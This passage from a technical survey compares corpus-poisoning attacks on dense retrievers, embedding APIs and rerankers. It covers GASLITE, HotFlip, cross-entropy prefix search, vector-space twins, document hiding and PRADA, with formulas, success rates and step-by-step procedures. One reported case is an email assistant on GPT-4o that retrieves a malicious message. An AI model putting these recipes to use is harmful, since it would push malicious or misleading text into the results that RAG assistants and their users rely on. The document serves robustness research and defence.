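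The conditions favored the attacker in two ways. The same language model wrote the attacker's sample and the test questions, so these are probably more alike than real customers' questions. E5 was also the fourth most vulnerable of the nine retrievers in the concept test, and the invented brand would presumably have appeared much less often with a model like aMPNet.

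## Why some retrievers are easier to attack than others

With ten passages per concept, GASLITE succeeded on every test query against Contriever and about a quarter of them against aMPNet. Both models have roughly 110 million parameters, so size can't explain the gap. The two main proposed causes are how long a retriever's vectors can become and how tightly they cluster. Most published comparisons don't separate whether an attack failed because the retriever was robust or because the attacker's search was poor.

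### Longer vectors

A dot-product retriever ranks passages by $\lVert p\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the length (*norm*) of the passage's vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the query's vector. A passage with a long vector can therefore outrank one whose vector is closer in angle to the query's.

In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues measured how much HotFlip inflates embedding norms on ArguAna. Against Contriever, adversarial passages had an average norm of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. Against Dragon+, a stronger dot-product retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. The advantage from a larger norm depends on the ratio, which was about 5 for Contriever and 1.08 for Dragon+. If a genuine passage of average norm has a cosine of 0.6 with a query, an adversarial passage of average norm outranks it on Contriever with any cosine above 0.12, so it can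 be almost perpendicular to the query. On Dragon+ it needs a cosine above 0.56, and HotFlip had very little effect on that retriever in this experiment.

Zhong and colleagues tested the role of length directly by clipping. They shortened every passage vector longer than a limit α to exactly α and left the rest alone:

$$E_{clip}(p) = E_p(p)\cdot\frac{\min(\lVert E_p(p)\rVert,\ \alpha)}{\lVert E_p(p)\rVert}$$

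With α at 1.75, the success rate of 50 passages against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary top-20 accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The passages' success clearly depended on the length of their vectors. An attacker who knew about the limit would build different passages, and Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this on Contriever-MS by penalizing vector length during the search. After a filter removed all passages with abnormally long vectors, the attack still reached 9.6% of concept queries, compared with 99.9% for the unrestricted attack. The researchers expect better tuning to raise the figure.

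Dot-product scoring alone doesn't make a retriever easy to attack. All the retrievers in the 2025 reproduction use it, but the share of Natural Questions queries for which 50 passages succeeded ranged from 7.0% to 99.2% depending on the retriever. The attacker also has to find text that produces a long vector, and some models make this difficult. ANCE, for example, ends with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a roughly constant length. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's known-query test, adding GASLITE's trigger to an unrelated toxic statement raised its average dot product with the query from 698 to only 719 on ANCE, compared with 0.46 to 3.45 on Contriever. ANCE therefore probably behaves much like a model that scores by cosine similarity. It isn't yet known why mMPNet also limits vector length.

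Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models, but the two Contriever models account for most of the difference. In the concept test with ten passages, the four dot-product models average 79% and the five cosine models 52%. Without the Contriever models, the dot-product average is 58%, and the two remaining models, ANCE and mMPNet, were harder to attack than the cosine models Arctic and E5. mMPNet and aMPNet are a better comparison because they start from the same pretrained network. GASLITE reached 55.6% of queries on mMPNet, which uses the dot product, and 26.5% on aMPNet, which uses cosine. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

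### Texts that all look alike

Vector length has no effect on cosine models, but attacks on them in the same test still had success rates from 26.5% to 79.0%. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this variation to *anisotropy*, which means that a model's vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions, so even two random texts look similar. If 768-dimensional vectors were evenly spread, two random ones would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

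A narrow cone puts the centroid close to every query. If $n$ query vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the best average similarity that a single passage can have with them is the length of their centroid $m$:

$$\lVert m\rVert = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{n-1}{n}\,c}\ \approx\ \sqrt{c}$$

An average cosine of 0.04 allows a similarity of about 0.2, and an average cosine of 0.64 allows 0.8.

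Genuine passages lie in the same cone, however, so their scores rise too. A simplified model shows why the attacker still gains. Suppose every query and genuine passage vector combines a shared direction $u$ with an individual part perpendicular to it. A query and a genuine passage then have a cosine of $c + (1-c)s$, where $s$ is the cosine between their individual parts. An adversarial passage pointing along $u$ has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with every query, so it outranks the genuine passage when

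$$\sqrt{c} > c + (1-c)\,s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s < \frac{\sqrt{c}}{1+\sqrt{c}}$$

For $c = 0.04$, the adversarial passage outranks only genuine passages with $s$ below 0.17. For $c = 0.64$, the limit is 0.44, so the same attack works against much more relevant passages. The limit never rises above 0.5, so a genuine passage with $s$ above 0.5 always wins in this model. To beat such a passage, the attacker has to move the adversarial passage closer to particular queries and use more passages to cover the other queries.

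A *hub* is a vector that is close to an unusually large number of others, and the existence of such vectors is called *hubness*. An attacker who tries to place a passage's vector near the centroid of many queries is in effect trying to create a hub.

The known-query test includes the average cosine between a query and an unrelated toxic statement, which allows a rough check of the anisotropy explanation. The table compares this cosine with GASLITE's top-10 success rate for one passage per concept, and with the simulated perfect attack that uses 100 vectors against arbitrary queries.

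| Cosine retriever | Cosine with an unrelated statement | Concept, 1 passage (%) | Any query, perfect attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 42.6 | 47.1 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 51.4 | 81.1 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Four of the five retrievers fit the explanation, but Arctic doesn't. The measure may be part of the reason, since a model can embed queries in a different region from passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead measured anisotropy with random pairs of texts, and they present its link to attack success as a hypothesis. The two success columns rank the five retrievers in the same order. The perfect attack doesn't search for text, so these differences must come largely from the retrievers themselves rather than from how well GASLITE's search worked on each one.

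### Eight retrievers under the same attack

Most of these models are small by current standards. In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison of eight retrievers, six of them built from large language models. They ran a white-box HotFlip attack with 50 passages of 50 tokens each and tested it on unseen queries from three datasets. One of these, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The figures are top-20 success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

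| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 110M | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 561M | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 4B | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8B | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Linq | 7B | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 8B | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8B | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that retrievers built from large language models resist poisoning better than older retrievers. The gap is very large if Contriever-MS represents the older retrievers, but Contriever-MS is also the only model in their table that uses the dot product. BGE-M3 is a fairer baseline because it uses cosine. It was easier to attack than all six newer models on HotpotQA, about as easy to attack as DIVER on Natural Questions, and harder to attack than DIVER and ReasonEmbed on MS MARCO.

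Li and colleagues then looked for properties that predict vulnerability. On MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity between random passages correlated strongly with attack success (r = 0.91, p < 0.01), as the anisotropy explanation would predict. The correlation is based on only seven retrievers, because they excluded Contriever-MS for its inflated norms. Four of the seven had success rates below 1% and the other three between 6% and 10%, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two small groups. They report no comparable result for poisoning on the other two datasets. Poisoning had no significant link on any of the three datasets with how evenly a model uses its dimensions or with the spectral norm of its weight matrices.

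A correlation doesn't show that spreading the vectors out would protect a retriever. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty on similar document vectors. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, this cut the average cosine similarity from 0.801 to 0.139 without changing retrieval quality. The penalty didn't consistently improve robustness to altered queries, such as misspelled or reworded ones, which was the only kind of robustness they tested. It is still unknown whether the penalty would make poisoning harder.

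Within the Qwen3 family, larger models seem harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 25.1% on the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% on the 8-billion one. MS MARCO showed the same trend, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. Training also matters. ReasonEmbed starts from a Qwen3 model of the same size as the largest Qwen3-Embedding, but its developers trained it for queries that need reasoning. The attack succeeded more than twice as often on ReasonEmbed as on that Qwen3-Embedding model on every dataset. On MS MARCO, it succeeded 10.1% of the time on ReasonEmbed and 0.3% on Qwen3-Embedding.

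No one has yet explained GTE's zero. One possible cause is that GTE uses the tokens both before and after a token to represent it, while most large language models use only the tokens before it. Li and colleagues converted the smallest Qwen3 model to work this way and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, but this didn't consistently improve its robustness. They note that the change may need much more training to have an effect. GTE's developers haven't published the details of its training, so outsiders can't check the other possible causes.

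### Weak search, hard target or larger model?

The white-box test by Li and colleagues is not the worst-case upper bound they describe, because it uses HotFlip, which is not the strongest known attack. On the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, GASLITE reached the first ten results for an average of 43.0% of concept queries, ranging from 25.8% for iPhone queries to 74.2% for Harry Potter queries. On the 8-billion version, HotFlip's 50 passages reached only 0.3% of MS MARCO queries, even when counting the first 20 results.

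The two experiments differ in the range of queries, the attack and the model size, and nobody has varied these one at a time on the Qwen3 models. Other results suggest that the range of queries alone could produce a very large gap. On E5, GASLITE reached 70.4% of concept queries with ten passages but only 9.5% of arbitrary queries with a hundred. Model size had a much smaller effect on HotpotQA, where it roughly halved HotFlip's success.

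The contribution of the search method depends on the retriever. With 100 passages against arbitrary MS MARCO queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif recorded these top-10 success rates for HotFlip, GASLITE and the simulated perfect attack:

| Retriever | HotFlip (%) | GASLITE (%) | Perfect attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 4.4 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Arctic | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
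| MiniLM | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

HotFlip's figures alone can't establish that a retriever is robust, because all four look robust by that measure. MiniLM is hard to attack this way, but Arctic is an easy target that HotFlip fails to exploit. Contriever also looks safe here, although Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip to reach 98.6% of its MS MARCO queries with half as many passages. Their passages didn't have to contain a fixed message or survive conversion to text and back, and their search didn't have to finish in about an hour. They also counted a query as reached if one of their passages appeared in the first 20 results.

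The low figures for the large retrievers therefore can't show whether those models resemble Arctic or MiniLM. GTE's zero is the hardest to interpret, since the search may be failing on that model. GASLITE reached 20.3% of concept queries on Stella, and Ben-Tov and Sharif think that tuning the attack for larger models would raise this. Li and colleagues don't report running the simulated perfect attack on GTE. That test would help to show whether the search is failing, and it would take little compute because it needs only vectors.

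### ColBERT and BM25

ColBERT is harder to attack because a passage must match many query tokens individually. It also scales each token vector to length 1, so the attacker gains nothing from long vectors. Longer passages have room for more matches. When Zhong and colleagues lengthened ten passages from 50 to 250 tokens, their success rate on Natural Questions rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. Fifty of the longer passages reached 20.1%, slightly above the 18.8% they reported for one DPR model with 50-token passages. Late interaction made the attack harder, but some single-vector retrievers were comparably resistant, and these tests used only HotFlip.

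BM25's formula explains why the passages that Zhong and colleagues built against it, each one common word repeated, never reached the top 20. A query word that occurs $f$ times in a document contributes

$$\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,\tfrac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\big)}$$

to the score, where IDF is larger for rarer words, $|d|/\text{avg}$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. With common settings (0.9 and 0.4) and a document of average length, fifty copies of a word contribute less than twice as much as one copy. The words that many queries share, such as "what", are also the ones with the lowest weight. A passage aimed at a broad group of queries therefore scores poorly for all of them.

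The 0% result applies only to that kind of attack. Zhong and colleagues grouped the queries by their Contriever vectors, which doesn't necessarily put queries with the same rare words together. An attacker who knows the query, or just its rarest words, can still use query stuffing.

### Why Contriever is a poor stand-in

Many papers on poisoning RAG systems test their attacks on Contriever, an unusual retriever whose vectors can become very long. It also ranks MS MARCO passages poorly because its developers didn't train it on that dataset, so an adversarial passage has weaker competition. It scores 20.6% on nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, while the other eight retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested score between 36.5% and 41.8%. Even a single passage made by query stuffing was retrieved for 16.4% of unseen concept queries on Contriever, but for none on the other eight.

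Training on MS MARCO only partly solves the problem. Contriever-MS ranks passages about as well as the others and resists stuffing, but a single GASLITE passage was still retrieved for nearly all of its concept queries.

Testing on Contriever can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Clipping vector lengths stopped nearly all the attacks on Contriever, but it would not protect a cosine model, which already ignores length. aMPNet and MiniLM are much harder tests of an attack, and Arctic is a useful addition because it uses cosine similarity and is still easy to attack.

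## Attacks that use only an embedding interface, or no knowledge of queries

The attacks described so far need the retriever's weights and a sample of the queries, and a real attacker may have neither. OpenAI and Voyage sell access to their embedding models without releasing the weights, and companies rarely publish their users' searches. Researchers have mostly dropped these two requirements one at a time.

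### Copying the query

Query stuffing requires only the query, not access to a model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's known-query test, the passage was an unrelated toxic statement followed by a copy of the query. The table shows how often the passage ranked in the top ten and how often it ranked first.

| Retriever | In the first ten (%) | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96 | 59 |
| Arctic | 90 | 84 |
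| E5 | 59 | 27 |
| Contriever-MS | 59 | 14 |
| GTR-T5 | 57 | 29 |
| mMPNet | 45 | 12 |
| MiniLM | 33 | 10 |
| aMPNet | 33 | 6 |
| ANCE | 31 | 6 |

On Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, stuffing reached the first ten for every query.

A stuffed passage contains a toxic statement as well as the query, and the statement moves its vector away from the query's. Whether the passage still ranks high enough depends on how competing passages score. Stuffed passages had almost the same average cosine with their queries on Arctic (0.635) as on MiniLM (0.618), but they succeeded almost three times as often on Arctic, presumably because genuine passages score lower on that model. Repeating the query to fill the whole trigger worked less well than including it once. Stuffing also requires knowing the query, and in the concept test it worked only on Contriever.

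### Searching through the interface

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues published a stronger attack for a single known query. It needs only an embedding interface. The attacker puts a short prefix $x$ in front of a fixed message $m$ and looks for the prefix that maximizes

$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\ E(x \,\Vert\, m)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model, $q$ is the query and $\Vert$ joins two texts. Without gradients, the attacker has no estimate of which tokens would help. The attack instead uses the *cross-entropy method*, a sampling technique that statisticians first developed for simulating rare events. It maintains a table of probabilities, one for each token at each position in the prefix, and gradually shifts them towards tokens that appear in high-scoring prefixes. With the paper's default settings, it works like this:

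1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each of ten positions.
2. Draw 5,000 prefixes at random from these probabilities.
3. Attach each prefix to the message, request the embedding of the whole text, and calculate its cosine with the query.
4. Keep the 1,000 prefixes with the highest scores.
5. Update the probabilities from the kept prefixes and return to step 2.

After 30 rounds, the attacker uses the best prefix found. The update for token $v$ at position $i$ in round $t$ is

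$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{(t)}(v) + \alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

where $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of kept prefixes that have $v$ at position $i$, and $\alpha$ is 0.55. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so each starts with a probability of 0.00002. If a token appears at some position in just one of the 1,000 kept prefixes, its probability there rises to 0.45 × 0.00002 + 0.55 × 0.001, or about 0.00056. In the first round, the attacker could expect to draw it at that position 0.1 times in 5,000 prefixes, and in the second round nearly three times. If it was in the first 1,000 by luck, it will probably drop out again. If it really raises the score, its share grows from round to round.

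The whole search calls the interface 150,000 times. Trying every token in the vocabulary at each of the ten positions in turn would take 500,000 calls.

Treating the positions independently is a simplification, because a token's effect on a text's meaning usually depends on its neighbours. Chang and colleagues prove that the search gets close to the best prefix, with high probability, if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each position. They argue that real embedding models roughly meet this condition, since many of them average over the tokens and so are not very sensitive to their order. One of their experiments supports this for most of the models tested. When they scattered the ten tokens of a finished prefix at random through the message, two of the models still returned the passage in the first five results for more than 90% of queries, but on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small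 the success rate fell to 6%. The search still works on that model, so it doesn't need the property that the proof assumes, but the attacker has to optimize the tokens in the positions where they will appear.

### How near to 100%?

Chang and colleagues report near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models. They ran all 11 benchmarks on only one model, GTE-ModernBERT, and compared the eight models on only one benchmark, the financial questions of FiQA. They used 100 queries from each benchmark, inserted a single passage for each query, and checked whether it reached the top five results.

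On seven of the benchmarks, prefixes of five to ten tokens made retrieval almost certain. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time, and sometimes more than 90%. Query stuffing reached only about 20% on ArguAna. The eight models tested on FiQA included three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding and closed models from OpenAI, Voyage and Alibaba. The paper describes the attack as near-perfect on all eight, but reports 80% for OpenAI's model in a separate test of prefix placement.

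The size of the collection made no visible difference. FEVER, with 5.4 million passages, was among the easiest targets. Success depended on how well the genuine passages matched the query. Chang and colleagues measured this by the similarity of the fifth-ranked genuine passage, the score the adversarial passage has to beat. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The easiest questions to target are therefore those that the collection answers badly.

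The attacker doesn't need to know the query's exact wording. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the queries after building the passages, success fell by less than 10% on most datasets, and optimizing a prefix for several paraphrases at once made up the loss. They also tested an email assistant that often rewrote the user's question before searching. With GPT-4o as the assistant's model, one of the malicious messages reached the first five results for every question when it used the ten-token prefix, but for only 56% of questions when it used query stuffing. This test used only ten questions about one person's emails.

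A prefix can also be reused with other messages. Attaching one prefix to messages it was not optimized for raised their similarity to the query from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. The attacker can therefore change the message without searching for a new prefix, though Chang and colleagues report only similarities for this test, not how often the new passages ranked in the top five.

### A whole concept through OpenAI's interface

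*TROPT* includes a test of an attack on a whole concept, using the Harry Potter queries from Ben-Tov and Sharif's study. The attacker had 61 of the queries, and the researchers tested on the other 62. For each of two retrievers, they added ten passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. Each passage contained a malicious statement followed by a trigger optimized to maximize cosine similarity to the average of the attacker's query vectors, which an attacker can calculate from the interface's output alone.

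The two retrievers were E5-base-v2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and the adversarial passages reached the first ten results for 72% to 76% of the held-out queries. The researchers attacked E5 using GASLITE, with full access to the gradients. Only the attack on OpenAI's model was black-box. It used random search, which other researchers had developed for jailbreaking chatbots. This method changes a short run of tokens at a random place in the trigger, measures the new similarity, and keeps the change if this has increased. In the configuration that *TROPT* uses for its benchmarks, each step tries 128 such changes, each to four neighbouring tokens at first and to fewer later. As a control, the researchers inserted the ten statements without triggers, and these appeared far less often.

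The attack without gradients did about as well as the one with them, since the gap between 72% and 76% is only two or three of the 62 test queries. But the two attacks targeted different models, and nobody knows how GASLITE would do on OpenAI's model, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless. Harry Potter may also be an unusually easy concept to attack, as it was when Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

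*TROPT* gives a better-controlled comparison of 14 search methods, which all attacked the same four open embedding models with equal computing budgets. The three best all used gradients. The ranking was almost the same as in an earlier test on jailbreaking (a rank correlation of 0.94). In that earlier test, RAL, the best method without gradients, roughly matched GCG, the standard gradient-based attack on chatbots. Gradients therefore seem to help, but an attacker can get much of the benefit without them by choosing a good search method. The cross-entropy search was not among the 14.

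Both interface attacks assume that the attacker can call the same embedding model that the search system uses. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to guess it, and triggers built for one model often fail on another.

### Queries written by a language model

The simplest way to attack without a sample of real queries is to have a language model write the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that synthetic queries can replace the real sample in their concept attacks. They used synthetic queries in their test with the invented phone brand, but the evaluation questions were synthetic too.

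An attacker with only an embedding interface could easily use synthetic queries. They would ask a language model for questions about the concept, embed them through the interface, and use random search to find text whose embedding is close to their average embedding. This would require neither the embedding model's weights nor users' search histories. The *TROPT* test is similar, but its 61 queries came from real users.

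### Aiming at the collection instead

An attacker who can read some of the collection could aim at its passages, on the assumption that queries will lie near the passages that answer them. In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues divided a collection into clusters with k-means and built one adversarial passage for each cluster. The search is the same as before, with the average vector of a batch of passages, $\bar E_p(C_b)$, in place of the average query vector:

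$$a \approx \arg\max_{a'}\ \bar E_p(C_b) \cdot E_p(a')$$

The attack was tested on ArguAna and FiQA by adding passages equal to between 0.01% and 0.5% of the collection's size. At 0.01% (about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA), the added passages reached the first 20 results for more than 80% of queries on both Contriever and Contriever-MS. The attack had very little effect on Dragon+ and both versions of DPR.

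The high figures probably have more to do with Contriever than with the method. This experiment produced the unusually long vectors on Contriever. Their direction needed to be only roughly right, so replacing queries with passages weakened the attack only slightly. Dragon+ offers almost no such advantage.

The setting is also less restrictive than it sounds. Li and colleagues motivate it with an attacker who submits questions and collects the passages returned, but in their experiment they clustered the entire collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker has sample queries but can't read the collection. Either the collection or sample queries could be easier to get. Anyone can download Wikipedia, while a company's internal documents may be harder to see than the questions its staff are likely to ask.

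### Searching among vectors instead of words

HotFlip changes one token at a time, although the retriever compares whole texts. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) instead work on the vectors directly and turn the result back into text at the end. The attacker picks an existing document and tries to create a meaningless text that the retriever places near it. The retriever should then return this text for the same queries as the original document, so the attacker doesn't need to know those queries.

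The attack uses two extra networks. The *reconstruction model* takes the retriever's vectors for all the tokens in a document and predicts the original tokens. The researchers trained one for each retriever on the MS MARCO passages, and on Wikipedia text these models recovered about 98% to 99% of tokens. The *perturbation model* is a small network that the attacker trains from scratch for every document. It shifts the document's token vectors $e_d$ to new values $\varphi(e_d)$ so as to minimize

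$$L = \text{MSE}\big(\varphi(e_d),\ e_d\big) - \min\big(\text{CE},\ \lambda\big)$$

The first term, the mean squared distance between the new and old vectors, keeps them close. CE is the cross-entropy between the original tokens and the reconstruction model's predictions from the shifted vectors. It grows as the original tokens become less likely, so subtracting it rewards different words. This reward would outweigh the first term if it had no limit, so the attack caps it at λ = 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for an original token. The reconstruction model then converts the shifted vectors into the adversarial text.

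To test the attack, the researchers used up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. For each query, they took the top-ranked document and built a twin of it without using the query. The retriever was SimLM, another BERT-sized model. The table compares the attack with HotFlip on the same task. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so lower values mean more natural wording.

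| Dataset | First 10, HotFlip (%) | First 10, vector search (%) | First 50, HotFlip (%) | First 50, vector search (%) | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 68.2 | 43.4 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 6,033 | 189 |
| TREC 2020 | 61.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 6,391 | 166 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3 | 49.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 8,022 | 231 |
| Quora | 52.7 | 32.0 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 59,469 | 462 |
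| FiQA | 58.0 | 37.0 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 6,072 | 159 |
| Touché-2020 | 44.9 | 42.2 | 54.4 | 63.3 | 14,038 | 522 |

The researchers call the two attacks comparable in effectiveness, which is fair for the first 50 results. In the first ten, HotFlip did better on every dataset, often by more than 20 points. One likely reason is that the new attack's loss measures how close the shifted vectors are to the original, but the retriever embeds only the final text, which can produce different vectors. The new attack clearly improves on HotFlip in wording and speed, taking about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of HotFlip's time.

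The paper also reports an "attack success rate" with yet another meaning, the share of queries for which the adversarial document outranks at least one relevant document. This is easy when a query has many relevant documents. The rate was 98.4% on TREC 2019, which has about 95 relevant documents per query, and 4.3% on Quora, which has fewer than two.

The twins have low perplexity but are still nonsense. The researchers intend this, because their attacker wants to fill the results with useless documents. Some of the original meaning survives, and GPT-4o-mini classified between 8% and 25% of the twins, depending on the dataset, as expressing the same information as their originals. The method also doesn't provide a way to include a fixed message, so an advertiser would have to modify it.

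The attack also needs more than an embedding interface, because its reconstruction model requires a vector for every token and commercial interfaces normally return one vector for the whole text. Neither of its networks needs gradients from the retriever.

### An attack that hides documents

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attacker who has no weights, no interface and no real queries, and can only add about ten tokens to an existing document, as a Wikipedia editor or a Reddit commenter could. The attacker aims to push the document out of the results, whereas the other attacks in this section aim to get documents into them.

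The attacker starts by having a language model write several queries that the document would answer. The attack then runs on a surrogate model $g$, in this case a version of Qwen1.5 with 4 billion parameters. It looks for an edited document $d'$ that is far from even its closest query $X$:

$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X}\ \text{sim}\big(g(d'),\ g(X)\big)$$

The search alternates between two steps. It changes the added tokens to lower the document's highest similarity to any sample query, then changes the queries to bring them closer to the document again. The second step is meant to move the document away from its whole topic rather than only from the few queries the language model wrote.

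The researchers applied the attack to the relevant documents in four datasets and tested seven retrievers built from language models. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 50 results. Averaged over the datasets, recall fell from 44.2% to 37.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, the largest drop of the seven, but only from 33.3% to 32.9% on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. One comparison method, which had access to the real query, used a language model to write text meant to make the document harder to find. That text raised recall on all seven retrievers, probably because it stayed on the document's topic and added relevant words.

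Li and colleagues also ran one small test of the attack in reverse. They picked a random document from the economics dataset, treated it as the correct answer to every query, and optimized the added tokens to bring it closer to the sample queries. Its recall in the first 50 results rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They say that, with more work, the method may help promote a document for unrelated queries, but that it is unlikely to lift a document above others on the same topic. Promotion is harder because the document has to end up closer to the query than its competitors, not just move away from its original topic.

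## Editing a document with the help of an imitation ranker

An attacker who already has a page in the collection may want to raise its rank for one query while keeping it readable. Most research on such edits has targeted rerankers, and the first attacks, in 2020, were white-box. According to Wu and colleagues, Raval and Verma changed a document's tokens to lower its rank. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) raised documents' ranks instead. A *semantic collision* is a text unrelated to the query that the model scores as similar to it. To find one, Song and colleagues let each position in the inserted text hold a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, which makes the score a smooth function of the weights. They used gradients to adjust the weights, searched for real words close to the mixtures, and repeated both steps until the score stopped rising.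 Inserting the resulting text into irrelevant documents moved their median rank from 1,000 to about 10. A variant used a language model to guide word choice and make the text more fluent. Song and colleagues left black-box targets to later work.

### Imitating the ranker and swapping words

Black-box attacks followed in 2022 with PRADA, by Wu and colleagues. Several later attacks use the same recipe:

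1. Train a surrogate on the target's ranked lists.
2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find the words that most affect the document's rank.
3. Replace those words within a limit on how much may change.

PRADA treats the first document in each list of 100 as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. If $d^+$ is the first document for a query and $d^-$ is one of the others, the surrogate's score $f_s$ is trained with the loss

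$$\max\big(0,\ \beta - f_s(q,d^+) + f_s(q,d^-)\big)$$

which is zero once the first document outscores the other by a margin $\beta$, set to 1.

The attack uses a loss of the same form. The target's ranking has no usable gradient, so the surrogate's scores take its place. For a document $d$ in the list $L$, the attacker looks for an edited version $d^{adv}$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(q,d^{adv}) = \sum_{d' \in L\setminus d} \max\big(0,\ \beta - f_s(q,d^{adv}) + f_s(q,d')\big)$$

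Each competitor $d'$ adds to the loss until the edited document outscores it by the margin. The importance of token $i$ is the squared length of the loss gradient at its input embedding, $\lVert \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial e_i \rVert^2$. PRADA takes the $m$ most important tokens and moves their vectors in the direction that lowers the loss. The new vectors don't belong to real words, so it then looks for synonyms with similar vectors. Besides the limit on the document's overall similarity to the original, two constraints apply:

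$$\#\text{changed tokens} \le m, \qquad \cos(c_w, c_{w'}) \ge \lambda$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_{w'}$ are the vectors of the old and new words, taken from a separate set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep only synonyms close together. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, and $m$ to 50 for long documents and 20 for passages.

Suppose the query is "cheap flights to Lisbon" and the attacker's travel page ranks third. The surrogate scores the page 2.0 and its three competitors 4.5, 2.6 and 0.4. The competitors add 3.5, 1.6 and 0 to the loss, for a total of 5.1. The gradient is largest at the word "affordable", and the attack moves that word's vector to (0.6, 0.4). The permitted synonyms include "inexpensive", with the vector (0.3, 0.6), and "cheap", with (0.7, 0.3). The attack chooses "cheap" because its cosine with the new vector is 0.98, compared with 0.87 for "inexpensive".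 If this raises the page's score to 2.8, the loss falls to 3.5 and the surrogate ranks the page second.

PRADA then submits the edited page to the target and keeps the new word only if the page rises in the target's ranking. On a live search engine, the attacker would have to republish the page and wait for the index to update before judging each swap.

### How much PRADA's gradients contribute

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on a BERT reranker, with 200 queries from each of MS MARCO's document and passage collections. For each query they edited nine documents ranked between 11 and 100. The table compares PRADA with a simple form of spam that overwrites a run of words with terms from the query. All figures are percentages.

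| Measure | PRADA, documents | Query terms, documents | PRADA, passages | Query terms, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-improvement rate | 96.7 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 99.5 |
| Words changed | 4.0 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 24.0 |
| Similarity to the original | 95.2 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 85.6 |

PRADA beat the spam on documents but not on passages, which average only 58 words, leaving few to replace. Its main advantage was that its changes were harder to detect. Three annotators judged 85% of PRADA's documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the spam. An automatic spam detector at its strictest setting flagged 19.2% of PRADA's documents and 99.4% of the spam.

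The paper gives no top-*k* success rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* that PRADA improved document ranks by 40.1% on average, which would move a document from rank 60 to about 36.

The gradients contributed less to these results than the method's design suggests. When Wu and colleagues moved the word vectors in random directions instead of following the gradient, the rank-improvement rate on documents fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. Choosing the words to replace at random lowered it to 86.1%. Removing the final step, which includes the synonym limit and the check against the target, lowered it to 39.6%. An attacker who can try up to 50 swaps and keep only those that help will usually gain at least one place, even if the method for choosing swaps is poor.

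### Adding an optimized opening

PAT, which Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, published the same year, leaves the passage's own words alone and puts a six-word trigger in front of them. Its surrogate learns from pairs of passages in the target's ranked lists, and only has to predict which of the two the target ranked higher. PAT then writes the trigger $t$ one word at a time, keeping several partial versions, and scores each by

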